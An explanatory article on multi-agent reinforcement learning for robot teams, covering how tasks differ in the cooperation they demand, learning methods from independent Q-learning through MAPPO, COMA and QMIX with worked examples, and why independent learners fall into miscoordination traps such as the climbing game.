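# Coordination among learning robots: how independent, partially cooperative and fully cooperative reinforcement learning behave as tasks demand more cooperation

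## What does it mean for a task to demand more cooperation?

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the part of machine learning in which several decision-makers, or agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. When the agents are robots, the intended uses include manufacturing, deliveries, harvesting, and search and rescue. *Distributed Reinforcement Learning for Robot Teams* (Wang, Damani and colleagues, 2022) explains that learning is appealing because the number of possible combinations of actions grows with the team, and hand-written controllers, which rely on their designer's intuition, cope poorly with that growth. The robots can ignore one another while they learn, share some of what they know, or learn as one team. How well each approach works depends on the task, particularly its coordination demand, which is how much the success of one robot's action depends on what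 the others do at the same time or in sequence.

### How one robot learns

At every step, a robot sweeping a floor alone is in some state s (its position and the dirt that remains), takes an action a, and receives a reward r. The reward is a number the designer assigns to outcomes, such as one point for each clean patch. The robot's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. Nobody tells the robot which actions are right, so it can find a good policy only by trying actions and keeping track of the rewards.

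Reward is immediate, while value looks ahead. The value of a state is the total reward the robot can expect from there onward, with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Turning into an empty corridor earns nothing, but it has a high value if a dirty room lies at the far end. Q-learning, probably the best-known method, stores an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state and corrects it after each step:

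Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

s′ is the next state, the maximum runs over the actions a′ available there, and the learning rate α sets the size of the correction. Suppose the old estimate is 4, the robot earns 1 point, the best estimate in the next state is 5, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The bracket comes to 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5, and the estimate rises to 4.15. Policy-gradient methods instead adjust the policy directly. Many of them also train a value estimate, called the critic, and use it to evaluate the policy's choices.

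A robot that always took the action with the highest estimate would never learn how good the other actions are. Learners therefore explore by acting at random some of the time, usually often at first and rarely later. A lone sweeper wastes a few moves this way, but in a team, one robot's random move can also spoil the outcome of another robot's good move.

### Several robots and one score

The usual formal model for a team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process (Dec-POMDP). Amato (2026), in *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, writes it as a tuple ⟨I, S, {Aᵢ}, T, R, {Oᵢ}, O, H, γ⟩.

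| Symbol | Meaning | Two robots carrying a table |
|---|---|---|
| I | the set of n agents | the two robots |
| S | the states of the world, with probabilities for the starting state | where the robots and the table are, and at what angle |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i; one choice per agent makes a joint action a = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ | grip, lift, step, wait |
| T(s, a, s′) | the probability that joint action a leads from state s to s′ | how the table moves under both robots' forces |
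| R(s, a) | the team reward, one number for everybody | points for progress with the table level |
| Oᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | the camera view and the load at its own end |
| O(a, s′, o) | the probability of the joint observation o once a has led to s′ | sensor noise, a tabletop that blocks the view |
| H, γ | the number of steps and the discount factor | the time limit |

At each step all the robots act at once, the world changes, every robot receives its own observation, and the team receives one reward. No robot sees the state, so robot i follows a local policy πᵢ that maps the robot's history hᵢ, the record of its own past actions and observations, to an action. The joint policy π = ⟨π₁, …, πₙ⟩ is the set of local policies, and the best one maximises the expected discounted sum of team rewards, E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ].

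Much of the difficulty comes from the robots' private views. Amato points out that if every robot saw the full state, a designer could work out the best joint action for each state and give every robot its part. This is not possible when each robot sees only its own history. Two robots with two actions and two possible observations each have 128 deterministic policies apiece over three steps, or 16,384 pairs. Over five steps, there are about 4.6 quintillion pairs. In the worst case, finding the optimum for a finite Dec-POMDP is essentially a doubly exponential problem, whereas the fully observable version is polynomial in the size of the system. The worst case is not typical, however, and practical methods do not search every pair.

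### Two rooms and a table

The same tuple can describe very different team problems. If two robots sweep separate rooms, the team reward is the sum R(s, a) = R₁(s₁, a₁) + R₂(s₂, a₂), and nothing that happens in one room affects the other. Robot 1's best policy is the same whatever robot 2 does, although a single team score makes learning noisier because it also rises when robot 2 finds dirt. *Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026), a mathematical study of language-model agents that plan robot routes, calls such a task separable because every agent can optimise its own part alone and a coordinator can accept all the improvements together. Its everyday example is one agent watering a garden while another goes shopping.

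Suppose the two robots now have to carry a table. If robot 1 lifts its end while robot 2 waits, robot 1 gains nothing, and the table tilts and may drop what is on it. The same is true for robot 2, so the result improves only if both robots change what they do at the same time. Ilin and Richtárik call this kind of situation a single-block trap, and they have to exclude it before they can prove that one-at-a-time improvements reach the optimum. Trial and error has the same problem here, because a robot that experiments alone collects evidence against lifting, which is the action the team needs.

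*CoHuB* (2026), a simulation benchmark for humanoid robots, includes a version of this task. Two robots take the legs at either end of a table, keep it level as they lift, and carry it through a doorway, one walking backwards and the other forwards, while a third keeps the way clear.

Carrying differs from sweeping in at least five respects, and they can vary separately.

The easiest way to measure how much cooperation a task demands is to count the robots that must act at once. In the multi-rover domain, a simulated exploration task, each point of interest has a coupling factor, the minimum number of rovers that must observe it at the same time for the observation to succeed. *Counterfactual Conditional Likelihood Rewards for Multiagent Exploration* (2026) uses this domain and notes that higher factors make coordination harder. Simple arithmetic shows one reason: if each robot picks at random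 among five actions and only one of them helps, two robots find the right combination once in 25 attempts on average, three once in 125, and four once in 625.

The consequences of a failed attempt can be mild or severe, regardless of how many robots take part. Two robots learning to carry a tray of glasses, for example, risk a worse failure than two learning to carry cushions. In *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, Claus and Boutilier (1998) varied the penalty for failure in a small game. Two agents choose among three actions each. They earn 10 points if both pick the first or both pick the third, 2 points if both pick the second, and a penalty k if one picks the first while the other picks the third. Every other combination earns nothing. With the best reward fixed at 10 points, the learners settled on a 10-point combination less often as the penalty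 grew more severe, over a range from 0 to −100. The plotted runs used agents that keep track of joint actions, but the same general pattern held for agents that ignore each other.

Tasks also differ in how closely robots must time their actions. Brown and Jennings (1995), in *A pusher/steerer model for strongly cooperative mobile robot manipulation*, call a strategy strongly cooperative when it is "not trivially serializable", meaning roughly that it can't easily be rewritten so that one robot finishes its part before the next begins. In the doorway task in *CoHuB*, the third robot can open the door well before the table arrives, but the other two must lift the table together. How exact their timing must be depends on how long the two ends can differ in height before the load shifts.

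In Brown and Jennings's system, one robot pushes and another steers, with the object between them, so each robot's force reaches the other through the object. When robots are physically linked like this, the model's transition function T no longer splits into one part per robot, and a robot's motion depends on its partner even when neither has much to decide. Physical linkage often comes with tight timing, but either can occur without the other. Two robots crossing at a narrow junction need good timing but never touch, while two robots leaning on a heavy crate are in constant contact but can pause whenever they like.

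The last source is the number of equally good but incompatible conventions. Claus and Boutilier also studied a game with two actions per agent that pays 10 points when the choices match and nothing otherwise. Against a partner who acts at random, each action is worth 5 on average, so neither looks better. Agents that gradually came to favour the action with the higher estimated value coordinated quickly, reaching each of the two solutions in about half of the trials. This arbitrary choice causes problems only when an agent is paired with a partner that settled on the other solution.

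In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) tried something similar with language models in simulated driving scenes. They trained one model on the American convention of moving right for an emergency vehicle and another on an Indian convention of moving left. The mixed pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without this training failed in 2 of 40. These models were not robots learning from reward, but the failure does not depend on how the agents learned their conventions.

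Carrying a table allows far more than two conventions. In *TeamHOI* (2026), simulated humanoids have to choose positions from 64 candidate contact points along the table's edge, with nobody assigning places. If the points are evenly spaced around a round table, they form 32 opposite pairs, all equally stable for two carriers. The robots can coordinate partly because the later arrival can see where the earlier one is standing. Coordination would be much harder if two robots had to commit at the same moment without seeing each other.

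### Why more robots need not mean more demand

Team size alone doesn't determine how much coordination a task demands. *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems* (Karam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of identical warehouse robots that bring packages to a loading zone. A small package takes one robot to move, a medium one takes two, and a large one takes three. If all the packages are small, each robot can take the nearest one and the team will still clear the warehouse, though somewhat wastefully, because two robots may head for the same package. With the same team and the same goal, large packages require three robots to meet at each one.

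A team can just as easily grow without its task demanding more cooperation. *Beyond Robustness* (Prorok, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) describes warehouse teams whose hourly output rises in proportion to the number of robots, provided that the robots stay out of each other's way. Crowding creates a need for coordination. But if each robot sweeps its own closed room, twenty robots need no more coordination than two.

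Extra robots can make a demanding task easier. Suppose again that each robot has a one-in-five chance of choosing the useful action, and that a package needs three robots to choose it. A team of exactly three succeeds by luck 0.8 per cent of the time. If surplus robots do no harm, a team of ten succeeds about 32 per cent of the time, because it needs only three or more of its robots to choose correctly.

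The number of joint actions grows with the size of the team. Twenty robots with five actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions, and a learner that treats the team as one large robot has to choose among all of them, even if each robot works alone in a separate room. A large team can therefore be hard to train centrally even when the task requires no coordination.

A task can also demand more cooperation from some members of a team than from others. *Approximate Global Convergence of Independent Learning in Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) gives an artificial example with three agents. The first two always share the same state, which stays the same when their actions match and flips when they differ, and each earns a reward only when the state stays the same. If two of the three agents are treated as a single unit, the dependence that remains between learners varies with which two are chosen.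 An average over the team would hide how closely the first two depend on each other. Similarly, counting the robots in the doorway task would hide that the two carriers depend on each other far more closely than either depends on the robot at the door.

### Miscoordination and conflict of interest

Two robots may jam in a doorway because of either miscoordination or conflict. Hammond and colleagues define miscoordination as agents with the same goal failing to fit their behaviour together, and conflict as agents with different goals failing to cooperate. They count goals as the same only if the agents rank every outcome alike, as two robots do when a team reward goes to both or neither. Two robots that each want the only free charger have symmetric goals but not the same goal, because one robot's gain is the other's loss.

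Miscoordination and conflicting interests can't always be told apart by watching the robots. Wang and colleagues describe mixed settings, such as multi-robot path planning, in which each robot earns a reward for reaching its own destination but the operator judges the system by its total throughput. A robot that forces its way into the doorway first may then be doing exactly what its reward encourages. Under a team reward, the same jam would be miscoordination. The distinction matters because the two problems may need different remedies. Robots with identical goals can often solve the problem by having one announce its intended action and the others adapt to it, because, as Hammond and colleagues note, the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate. Where interests differ, a robot may bluff about its intended action, and the designer may have to change the rewards.

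### Three ways to learn, and two meanings of "fully cooperative"

In independent learning, each robot learns from its own observations, actions and rewards and treats the others as part of the environment. In partial cooperation, the robots share only some information, or learn jointly only in some situations or with some partners. In full cooperation, the robots learn from the whole team's observations and actions to pursue one team objective, although each robot may still act only on its own observations at run time.

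"Cooperation" has no settled meaning in the field. Karam and colleagues apply it to any robots that share a goal without hostile intent, including robots that pay each other no attention, while Prorok and colleagues reserve it for teamwork in which the whole achieves more than the sum of its parts. "Fully cooperative" is even more confusing, because it often describes the task rather than how the agents learn. Wang and colleagues define a fully cooperative setting as one in which all agents receive the same reward, and they list independent learning separately, as one of the ways to train. Amato likewise defines cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning by its single joint reward and includes independent Q-learning among its methods. Claus and Boutilier ran agents that ignored each other's actions and agents that tracked those actions through the same games, and called the games fully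 cooperative in both cases.

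## What do robots share under each learning scheme?

Claus and Boutilier's agents differed only in whether they tracked their partner's actions. Learning schemes for robots can also differ in whether the robots share information while they learn, while they work, or both; whether the reward goes to the team or to one robot; and whether each robot chooses its own action.

Robots often share more information in training than at run time, because much of the training happens in a simulator or a laboratory, where a computer can read every robot's sensors and the exact position of every object. A robot on a warehouse floor may have only its own camera. Amato classifies methods by when team-wide information is available. It is available throughout in centralised training and execution, and at no stage in decentralised training and execution. In the most common arrangement, centralised training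 with decentralised execution, robots learn with team-wide information and then act on their own observations.

A simplified version of the table task is enough to compare the learning rules. Two robots hold a table by its ends, and each can lift or wait. The team scores 10 if both lift, −4 if only one does and 0 if neither does, and the attempt then ends. Early in training, each robot lifts half the time. Suppose that on one attempt robot 1 lifts and robot 2 waits, so the team scores −4. What each robot learns from this depends on the scheme.

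### Independent learning

Independent Q-learning (IQL) gives every robot its own copy of the Q-learning rule. Robot i corrects the estimate for its own history hᵢ and its own action aᵢ:

Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

This rule omits the partner's action, although that action affects both the reward r and what robot i observes next. The estimate therefore averages over whatever the partner did during training. If the partner lifts half the time, lifting is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3 to robot 1, and waiting is worth 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2.

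Suppose both robots have learned these averages before the failed attempt. There is no next step, so the bracket for robot 1 is −4 − 3 = −7. With a learning rate of 0.1, its estimate for lifting falls from 3 to 2.3. Robot 2's estimate for waiting falls from −2 to −2.2. Robot 1 cannot tell that lifting was its part of the correct joint action.

Robot 1's environment changes because robot 2 is also learning, a problem called non-stationarity. If robot 2 comes to lift nine times in ten, lifting is worth 8.6 to robot 1, but robot 1's estimate is still near 3. If robot 2 stopped learning, robot 1 would face an ordinary single-robot problem, with robot 2 as part of its environment.

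Independent proximal policy optimisation (IPPO) applies PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method, to each agent separately. *Is Independent Learning All You Need in the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge?* (Schroeder de Witt, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) introduced a version in which a critic V(oᵢ) estimates the expected return from one agent's local observation, and the update has two steps.

The rule first compares the outcome with the critic's prediction. At each time step the difference is r + γV(oᵢ′) − V(oᵢ), and a weighted sum of these differences over the following steps gives the advantage Aᵢ, which measures how much better or worse the action was than expected. In the lifting task, the four combinations of actions are equally likely, so the critic's estimate is 0.25 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) + 0.25 × 0 = 0.5. The failed attempt has an advantage of −4 − 0.5 = −4.5 for both robots.

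The policy then shifts towards actions with a positive advantage and away from those with a negative one, within limits. If ρ is the new probability of the action divided by the old one, each robot maximises the average of

min( ρAᵢ, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) Aᵢ )

where "clip" holds ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε at 0.2, the value Schroeder de Witt and colleagues used, robot 1 gains nothing from this attempt by cutting its probability of lifting below 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The same limit applies to robot 2's probability of waiting. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues suggest that clipping may help a team to cope with non-stationarity, since it suppresses the most damaging updates.

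"Independent" describes the inputs to each robot's learning rule, but doesn't specify whether the reward is individual or shared. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues gave every agent the team reward. *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team* (2025) describes IPPO with an individual reward for each agent. A robot rewarded for its own deliveries gets a clearer signal about its own actions, but its interests may conflict with those of other robots, as they did at the doorway.

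### Critics that see the whole team

A robot needs its policy at run time but not its critic, so the critic can use any information the simulator provides during training, including information the robot won't have later.

Multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient (MADDPG) makes use of this. Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, gave each agent a critic Qᵢ(x, a₁, …, aₙ) that takes in the actions of all n agents along with x, which can be everybody's observations. Training moves the critic's estimate towards the target

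y = rᵢ + γ Qᵢ(x′, a₁′, …, aₙ′)

Slightly delayed copies of the agents' policies choose the next actions a₁′ to aₙ′, and a delayed copy of the critic evaluates them. Each agent i has its own reward rᵢ, so the same rule works for teammates that share one reward and for rivals.

MADDPG was built for continuous actions such as forces. To improve robot 1's policy, it calculates how the critic's estimate would change if robot 1's action changed slightly while the other robots' actions stayed the same. Suppose the critic estimates the value of a lift as −(f₁ − f₂)², where f₁ and f₂ are the two robots' lifting forces. If robot 1 uses 3 units of force and robot 2 uses 5, the slope is +4 for robot 1 and −4 for robot 2, so in that situation robot 1 learns to use more force and robot 2 learns to use less.

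Lowe and colleagues argue for including all the actions mainly because doing so removes a source of non-stationarity. Given the state and every agent's action, the probabilities of the next state don't depend on how the agents chose those actions. A critic for the lift-or-wait task can keep separate values of 10, −4, −4 and 0 for the four combinations of actions, and all four remain correct when robot 2 changes its policy. The argument is weaker in a longer task, because the value of the next state still depends on the robots' later actions, and their policies keep changing.

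Multi-agent PPO (MAPPO) makes a smaller change. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games*, Yu, Velu and colleagues (2021) kept PPO's clipped update and gave the value function global information, while each policy still used local observations. They call the version whose value function also has only local inputs IPPO. MAPPO's value function estimates the value of a situation without taking the current actions as input. In the failed lift its estimate is 0.5, and both robots again get an advantage of −4.5.

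The result matches IPPO's because the robots in this example observe everything relevant to the task. The same was true in Yu and colleagues' simulated football experiments, where each agent's observation described the full state, making the two methods identical. The methods differ when the robots observe different things. If robot 2's grip is slipping and only its own sensor detects this, robot 1's local critic still predicts a normal lift. A global critic predicts a poor one, so a failed lift counts less against robot 1's action.

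An equal advantage of −4.5 is still a crude verdict on the failed lift. Given that robot 1 lifted, the team would have scored 10 if robot 2 had lifted as well. Given that robot 2 waited, robot 1 could have done no better than 0. Counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients (COMA), the method Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, proposed, gives each robot a separate advantage:

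Aᵢ(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(aᵢ′ | hᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, aᵢ′))

Here a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all robots except robot i, and the sum runs over the actions aᵢ′ that robot i could have taken. The sum is the counterfactual baseline, the team's expected return if the other robots had acted as they did but robot i had sampled a new action from its policy.

With the critic's four values at 10, −4, −4 and 0, robot 1's baseline is 0.5 × (−4) + 0.5 × 0 = −2, and its advantage is −4 − (−2) = −2. Robot 2's baseline is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3, and its advantage is −4 − 3 = −7. Both robots become less likely to repeat their actions, but the update is much stronger for robot 2.

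COMA is based on difference rewards, which compare the team's actual reward with what it would have received if one agent had taken a default action. Foerster and colleagues point out that this usually takes extra simulations, and that someone has to choose the default action. COMA instead uses its critic to estimate the comparison.

This attempt still pushes robot 1 away from lifting, the action the team needs. But robot 1's advantage for lifting is −2 only when robot 2 doesn't lift. When robot 2 does, it is 10 − 3 = 7. The average is 2.5, so over many attempts robot 1 learns to lift. An accurate local critic gives the same average, because lifting is worth 3 to robot 1 and its current policy is worth 0.5, and 3 − 0.5 = 2.5.

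This match reflects a general result. Amato reports that, under mild assumptions, centralised and decentralised critics are theoretically equivalent for updating the policies. In practice they err in different ways. COMA's advantage for robot 1 varies between 7 and −2 depending on what robot 2 does, whereas a local critic that scores robot 1's actions gives a steady 2.5 but becomes outdated as robot 2 learns. A centralised critic is also harder to train when there are many robots, because it has to process more inputs.

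### Splitting the team's value between robots

In value factorisation, each robot has its own value function. Training combines these functions into an estimate for the whole team and compares that estimate with the team reward. After training, the robots keep their functions and use them to choose actions.

Value decomposition networks (VDN), which Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, introduced, combine the functions by adding them up:

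Q_tot(h, a) = Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ)

The training error is r + γ Σ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, aᵢ′) − Σ Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), and training adjusts every robot's network to reduce it.

Summing the robots' estimates makes a difference even when two robots sweep separate rooms. Suppose robot 1 collects 3 points of dirt, robot 2 collects 5, and the team reward is 8. Two independent Q-learners would each move their own estimate towards 8. VDN moves only the sum of the two estimates towards 8, and as the amount of dirt varies from day to day, each robot's function can learn to track the dirt in its own room. The individual values need not equal any expected return. The longer version of *QMIX*, *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), notes that each one is strictly a utility function, meaning a score for ranking actions.

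*QMIX* (2018) replaces the sum with a mixing network, a neural network that takes in the robots' separate values and produces Q_tot. The mixing can be nonlinear, but it must be monotonic:

∂Q_tot / ∂Qᵢ ≥ 0 for every robot i

QMIX keeps the mixing weights at zero or above, so raising one robot's value can never lower the team's. Separate networks, called hypernetworks, compute those weights from the global state, so robot 1's value can strongly affect the team's value in one state and barely affect it in another.

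The restriction is there so that the robots can act separately at run time. For that to work, each robot's best action must form part of the team's best joint action, a condition known as Individual-Global-Max, or IGM:

argmax Q_tot(h, a) = ⟨ argmax Q₁(h₁, a₁), …, argmax Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ) ⟩

"Argmax" means the action with the highest value. Suppose robot 1's values (Q₁) are 3 for lifting and 1 for waiting, and robot 2's (Q₂) are 4 and 2. If the team's estimate is Q_tot = 2Q₁ + 0.5Q₂, it is highest, at 8, when both lift, which is also each robot's highest-valued action. If the second weight is −0.5 instead, the estimate is 4 when both lift but 5 when robot 1 lifts and robot 2 waits. Robot 2 would still lift if it followed its own values, so the team's estimate would be 4 instead of 5.

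A team can satisfy IGM even when its learned estimate is wrong, because IGM is a condition only on that estimate. For example, no sum of separate values can reproduce the lifting scores of 10, −4, −4 and 0. *Beyond Monotonicity* (2025) drops QMIX's restriction, on the hypothesis that training can reach IGM-consistent solutions without it.

### Joint-action learners and central controllers

A joint-action learner is a robot that keeps a value for every combination of its own and its partners' actions. It therefore has to see what its partners did, at least afterwards. Claus and Boutilier's version counted how often its partner had taken each action, then used those frequencies to weight the joint values when choosing its next action.

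In the lifting task, if the partner has lifted half the time, lifting is worth 3 and waiting is worth −2, the same as for an independent learner. If the partner has lifted only one time in ten, lifting is worth 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × (−4) = −2.6 and waiting is worth −0.4, so the robot waits. Its value table lists lifting together at 10, but the robot cannot make its partner lift.

A central controller controls both ends. It treats the team as a single robot, with all the histories h as its input and a joint action a as its output:

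Q(h, a) ← Q(h, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(h′, a′) − Q(h, a) ]

The maximum now runs over joint actions. Once the controller has learned that lifting together is worth 10, it can command both robots to lift. It can also make robot 1's action depend on something only robot 2 has seen, which separate policies without communication cannot do. However, the robots must send every observation to the controller and receive commands back at each step. If the radio link fails, they have no policies of their own to fall back on.

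Storing joint-action values also takes a lot of memory. In *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat give the example of seven agents with six actions each. Independent learners need 7 × 6 = 42 values per state between them, while a table of joint actions needs 6⁷ = 279,936. An eighth robot would raise the totals to 48 and 1,679,616. If seven joint-action learners each kept their own table, they would store almost two million values per state.

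Neural networks do not store such tables, but a network with one output for each joint action would have the same size problem. COMA avoids this by taking the teammates' actions as inputs and producing a value for each action of one robot, which requires six outputs in Matignon and colleagues' example. IGM helps VDN and QMIX in a similar way by letting them find the best joint action through seven separate searches over six actions each.

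Some central controllers use coordination graphs as a shortcut, breaking the team's value into parts that each involve only a few robots. The Multi-Agent Transformer, which Amato also describes, picks actions for one robot at a time based on the earlier picks, so it considers 42 options in the seven-robot case. Because later choices depend on earlier ones, the method still needs central control or communication at run time.

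### The schemes side by side

Partial cooperation falls between these schemes. Two robots might exchange observations only when they are close together, or learn jointly at a doorway and separately everywhere else. The table entries for partial cooperation vary because the designer decides which information the robots share, in which situations and with which partners.

| Scheme | Shared in training | Shared at run time | Reward | Who chooses a robot's action |
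|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent learning (IQL, IPPO) | no observations or actions; often network weights | nothing | usually the team's, sometimes the robot's own | the robot |
| Partial cooperation | some information, or joint learning in some situations or with some partners | nothing, or selected information | the team's or the robot's own | the robot, or a small group together |
| MADDPG | all observations and actions | nothing | each robot's own, which may be the same for all | the robot |
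| MAPPO | global information for the critic | nothing | the team's | the robot |
| COMA | global information and all actions for the critic | nothing | the team's | the robot |
| VDN, QMIX | the robots' separate values; in QMIX also the global state | nothing | the team's | the robot |
| Joint-action learners | partners' actions | partners' past actions, if the robot keeps updating its counts | the team's, in Claus and Boutilier's games | the robot |
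| Central controller | all observations and actions | all observations, and orders to each robot | the team's | the controller |

"Nothing" in the run-time column means the method does not require robots to exchange information. Robots trained with QMIX can still watch each other through their cameras, and a designer can add a radio channel to any of these methods.

### Sharing weights without sharing information

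In many implementations, all the robots use the same neural network, an arrangement called parameter sharing or weight sharing. A network's weights are the numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how it turns an observation into an action. *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues, 2020) describes the usual procedure. Training adjusts one set of weights to reduce the error across all agents' experience. The network receives each agent's identity along with its observation, so that agents can still develop different behaviour.

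Suppose the two table-carriers have trained this way in simulation. The operator copies the finished network onto both robots and turns off the radio. Each robot then runs its copy on its own camera images. The shared weights give both robots the same rule for responding to an observation, but neither robot receives the other's observations. If a child steps in front of robot 2, robot 1 can react only when its own camera picks up the child or it senses the table stop.

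The identity input matters most when two robots receive the same observation but should act differently. If two identical robots approach a doorway from mirror-image positions, a deterministic shared policy without identities may send both forward or hold both back. Adding each robot's identity as an input allows the network to learn to send robot 1 first.

Sharing weights lets every robot's experience improve the same network, and it suits teams whose robots have the same sensors and actions. Papoudakis and colleagues applied it to mixed teams by padding shorter observations with zeros and setting the probability of impossible actions to zero, but they also cite evidence that a shared network can become a bottleneck when agents differ. Robots that learn on the job also need some connection to keep a single set of weights up to date.

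### Why one method can carry several labels

Parameter sharing is also a common reason papers disagree about which methods are independent. Foerster and colleagues trained a baseline called independent actor-critic with one network for all agents, but still considered the learning independent because each agent's value estimate depended only on its own history and action. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues likewise considered IPPO independent, since its only centralised element was its shared weights. They did not consider MAPPO independent, because its critic uses the full state. Papoudakis and colleagues list IPPO as having no centralised training, whether or not the agents share weights.

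Amato instead counts any parameter sharing as centralised training, because robots learning separately in the field could not do it. Wang and colleagues also class it as centralised training with decentralised execution. Foerster and colleagues' position and Amato's are both reasonable, since the first concerns the inputs to each value estimate and the second concerns whether the robots need a connection while they learn. A result for "independent" learners is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether they shared weights. The version in *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, with separate networks and individual rewards, differs greatly from the one Schroeder de Witt and colleagues tested.

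Papers also describe centralised critics differently. *Investigation of Independent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Multi-Agent Environments* (2021) describes both MADDPG and MAPPO as learning a separate critic for every agent. But Yu and colleagues shared one value network among agents of the same type in MAPPO, and Amato presents MADDPG with a single critic for cooperative tasks, where all agents have the same reward. Papers often describe the Multi-Agent Transformer as a method with decentralised execution, although Amato says it needs centralised execution.

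Some methods fall between the categories on any definition. Independent deep Q-learners usually store past experience and train on random samples of it, which can make learning unstable if the robots sample different moments. One remedy is for every robot to number its records by episode and time step and use the same random seed, so that they all sample the same moments. The robots share only the seed and the buffer size, and Amato says such a method could count as either decentralised or centralised training.

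## Why do robots that learn independently fail to coordinate?

An independent learner records what it did and what the team scored. If lifting its end of the table earned 10 points yesterday and −4 today, its partner may have changed its policy or made one random exploratory move, or a gripper may have slipped. The robot's record is the same in all three cases. In a 2012 survey of independent learners that share one reward, Matignon and colleagues traced coordination failures to five problems: incompatible optima, non-stationarity, random outcomes, teammates' exploration, and "shadowed" equilibria, which are good solutions that look bad while the partner is still unreliable. They acknowledge that the list may be incomplete.

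A joint action is a Nash equilibrium if no agent could raise its reward by changing only its own action. When all agents share one reward, the best joint action is an equilibrium. A mediocre joint action can also be an equilibrium, and independent learners often settle on one like this.

### Two right answers that clash

In the penalty game, Claus and Boutilier varied k, the penalty for a failed attempt. Agent 1 picks the row and agent 2 picks the column.

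| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | k |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | k | 0 | 10 |

If k is 0, actions a and c are equally good for each agent, but only two of their four combinations pay 10. If k were 10, all four would pay 10 and the agents could choose freely between a and c. The difficulty therefore arises when combining one agent's action from one optimum with the other agent's action from another gives a lower payoff, regardless of how many optima there are. Matignon and colleagues call this the Pareto-selection problem.

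Choosing between equally good joint actions turned out to be a mild problem on its own. With k at 0, all five algorithms in their comparison found an optimum in every one of 500 trials, even independent Q-learning, which has no mechanism for making that choice. Probably chance gives one action a slight lead, and the partner's best reply reinforces it as exploration fades. This can be slow. *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games* (Wei and Luke, 2016) plots a run of the penalty game in which both agents valued actions a and c at close to 10 for thousands of rounds. At about round 6,500 agent 1 suddenly settled on a, and agent 2 followed some 250 rounds later.

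### The climbing game

A second game from Claus and Boutilier is much harder, even though it has a single best joint action and therefore no tie for the agents to break.

| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Early in training both agents act more or less at random. Against a partner that picks each action a third of the time, agent 1's actions are worth:

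- a: (11 − 30 + 0) / 3 ≈ −6.3
- b: (−30 + 7 + 6) / 3 ≈ −5.7
- c: (0 + 0 + 5) / 3 ≈ 1.7

The table isn't quite symmetric, so agent 2's averages are −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7, but c still has the highest average. Both agents drift to c, and the team earns 5.

They don't stay there, because with agent 2 on c, agent 1 can earn 6 by switching to b. Agent 2 can then raise the score to 7 by also switching to b. From there, a lone switch to a would bring −30, and a lone switch to c would bring 0 or 6, depending on which agent made it. Since neither agent can improve the score alone, they stay at 7, even though switching to a together would bring 11. Claus and Boutilier plotted a run that went from 5 to 6 to 7 and then stayed at 7.

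Wei and Luke define the underlying error, relative overgeneralisation, as a preference for a suboptimal equilibrium because each agent's action in it does better when paired with arbitrary partner actions. Matignon and colleagues' concept of a shadowed equilibrium describes the same problem in terms of worst-case rewards. A joint action shadows an equilibrium if some deviation by a single agent from the equilibrium gives a lower reward than every such deviation from the joint action. In the climbing game, a single agent deviating from (a, a) can bring the team's reward down to −30, while the worst such deviation from (c, c) gives 0. So (c, c) shadows both the optimum, (a, a), and the equilibrium (b, b).

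Large penalties make the trap worse, but it can exist without any. In a game described by Wei and Luke, two agents each choose a, b or c. The reward is 10 if both choose a, 5 if both choose b, 7 if both choose c, 6 if one chooses b and the other c, and 0 otherwise. Against a partner who chooses at random, the average reward is 3.3 for a, 3.7 for b and 4.3 for c, so a ranks last even though the agents get the highest reward when both choose it.

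The trap needs at least three actions per agent, as Wei and Luke point out. In the lift-or-wait version of the table task, a lone lift penalizes both robots equally. Against a partner that lifts half the time, the penalty therefore lowers the average rewards for lifting and waiting by the same amount, and lifting stays 5 points ahead however harsh the penalty is. This changes if either robot can also leave the table and carry chairs, which earns the team 2 points whatever the other robot does. Against a partner that picks among the three actions at random, lifting earns less on average than carrying chairs once the penalty for a lone lift exceeds 6.

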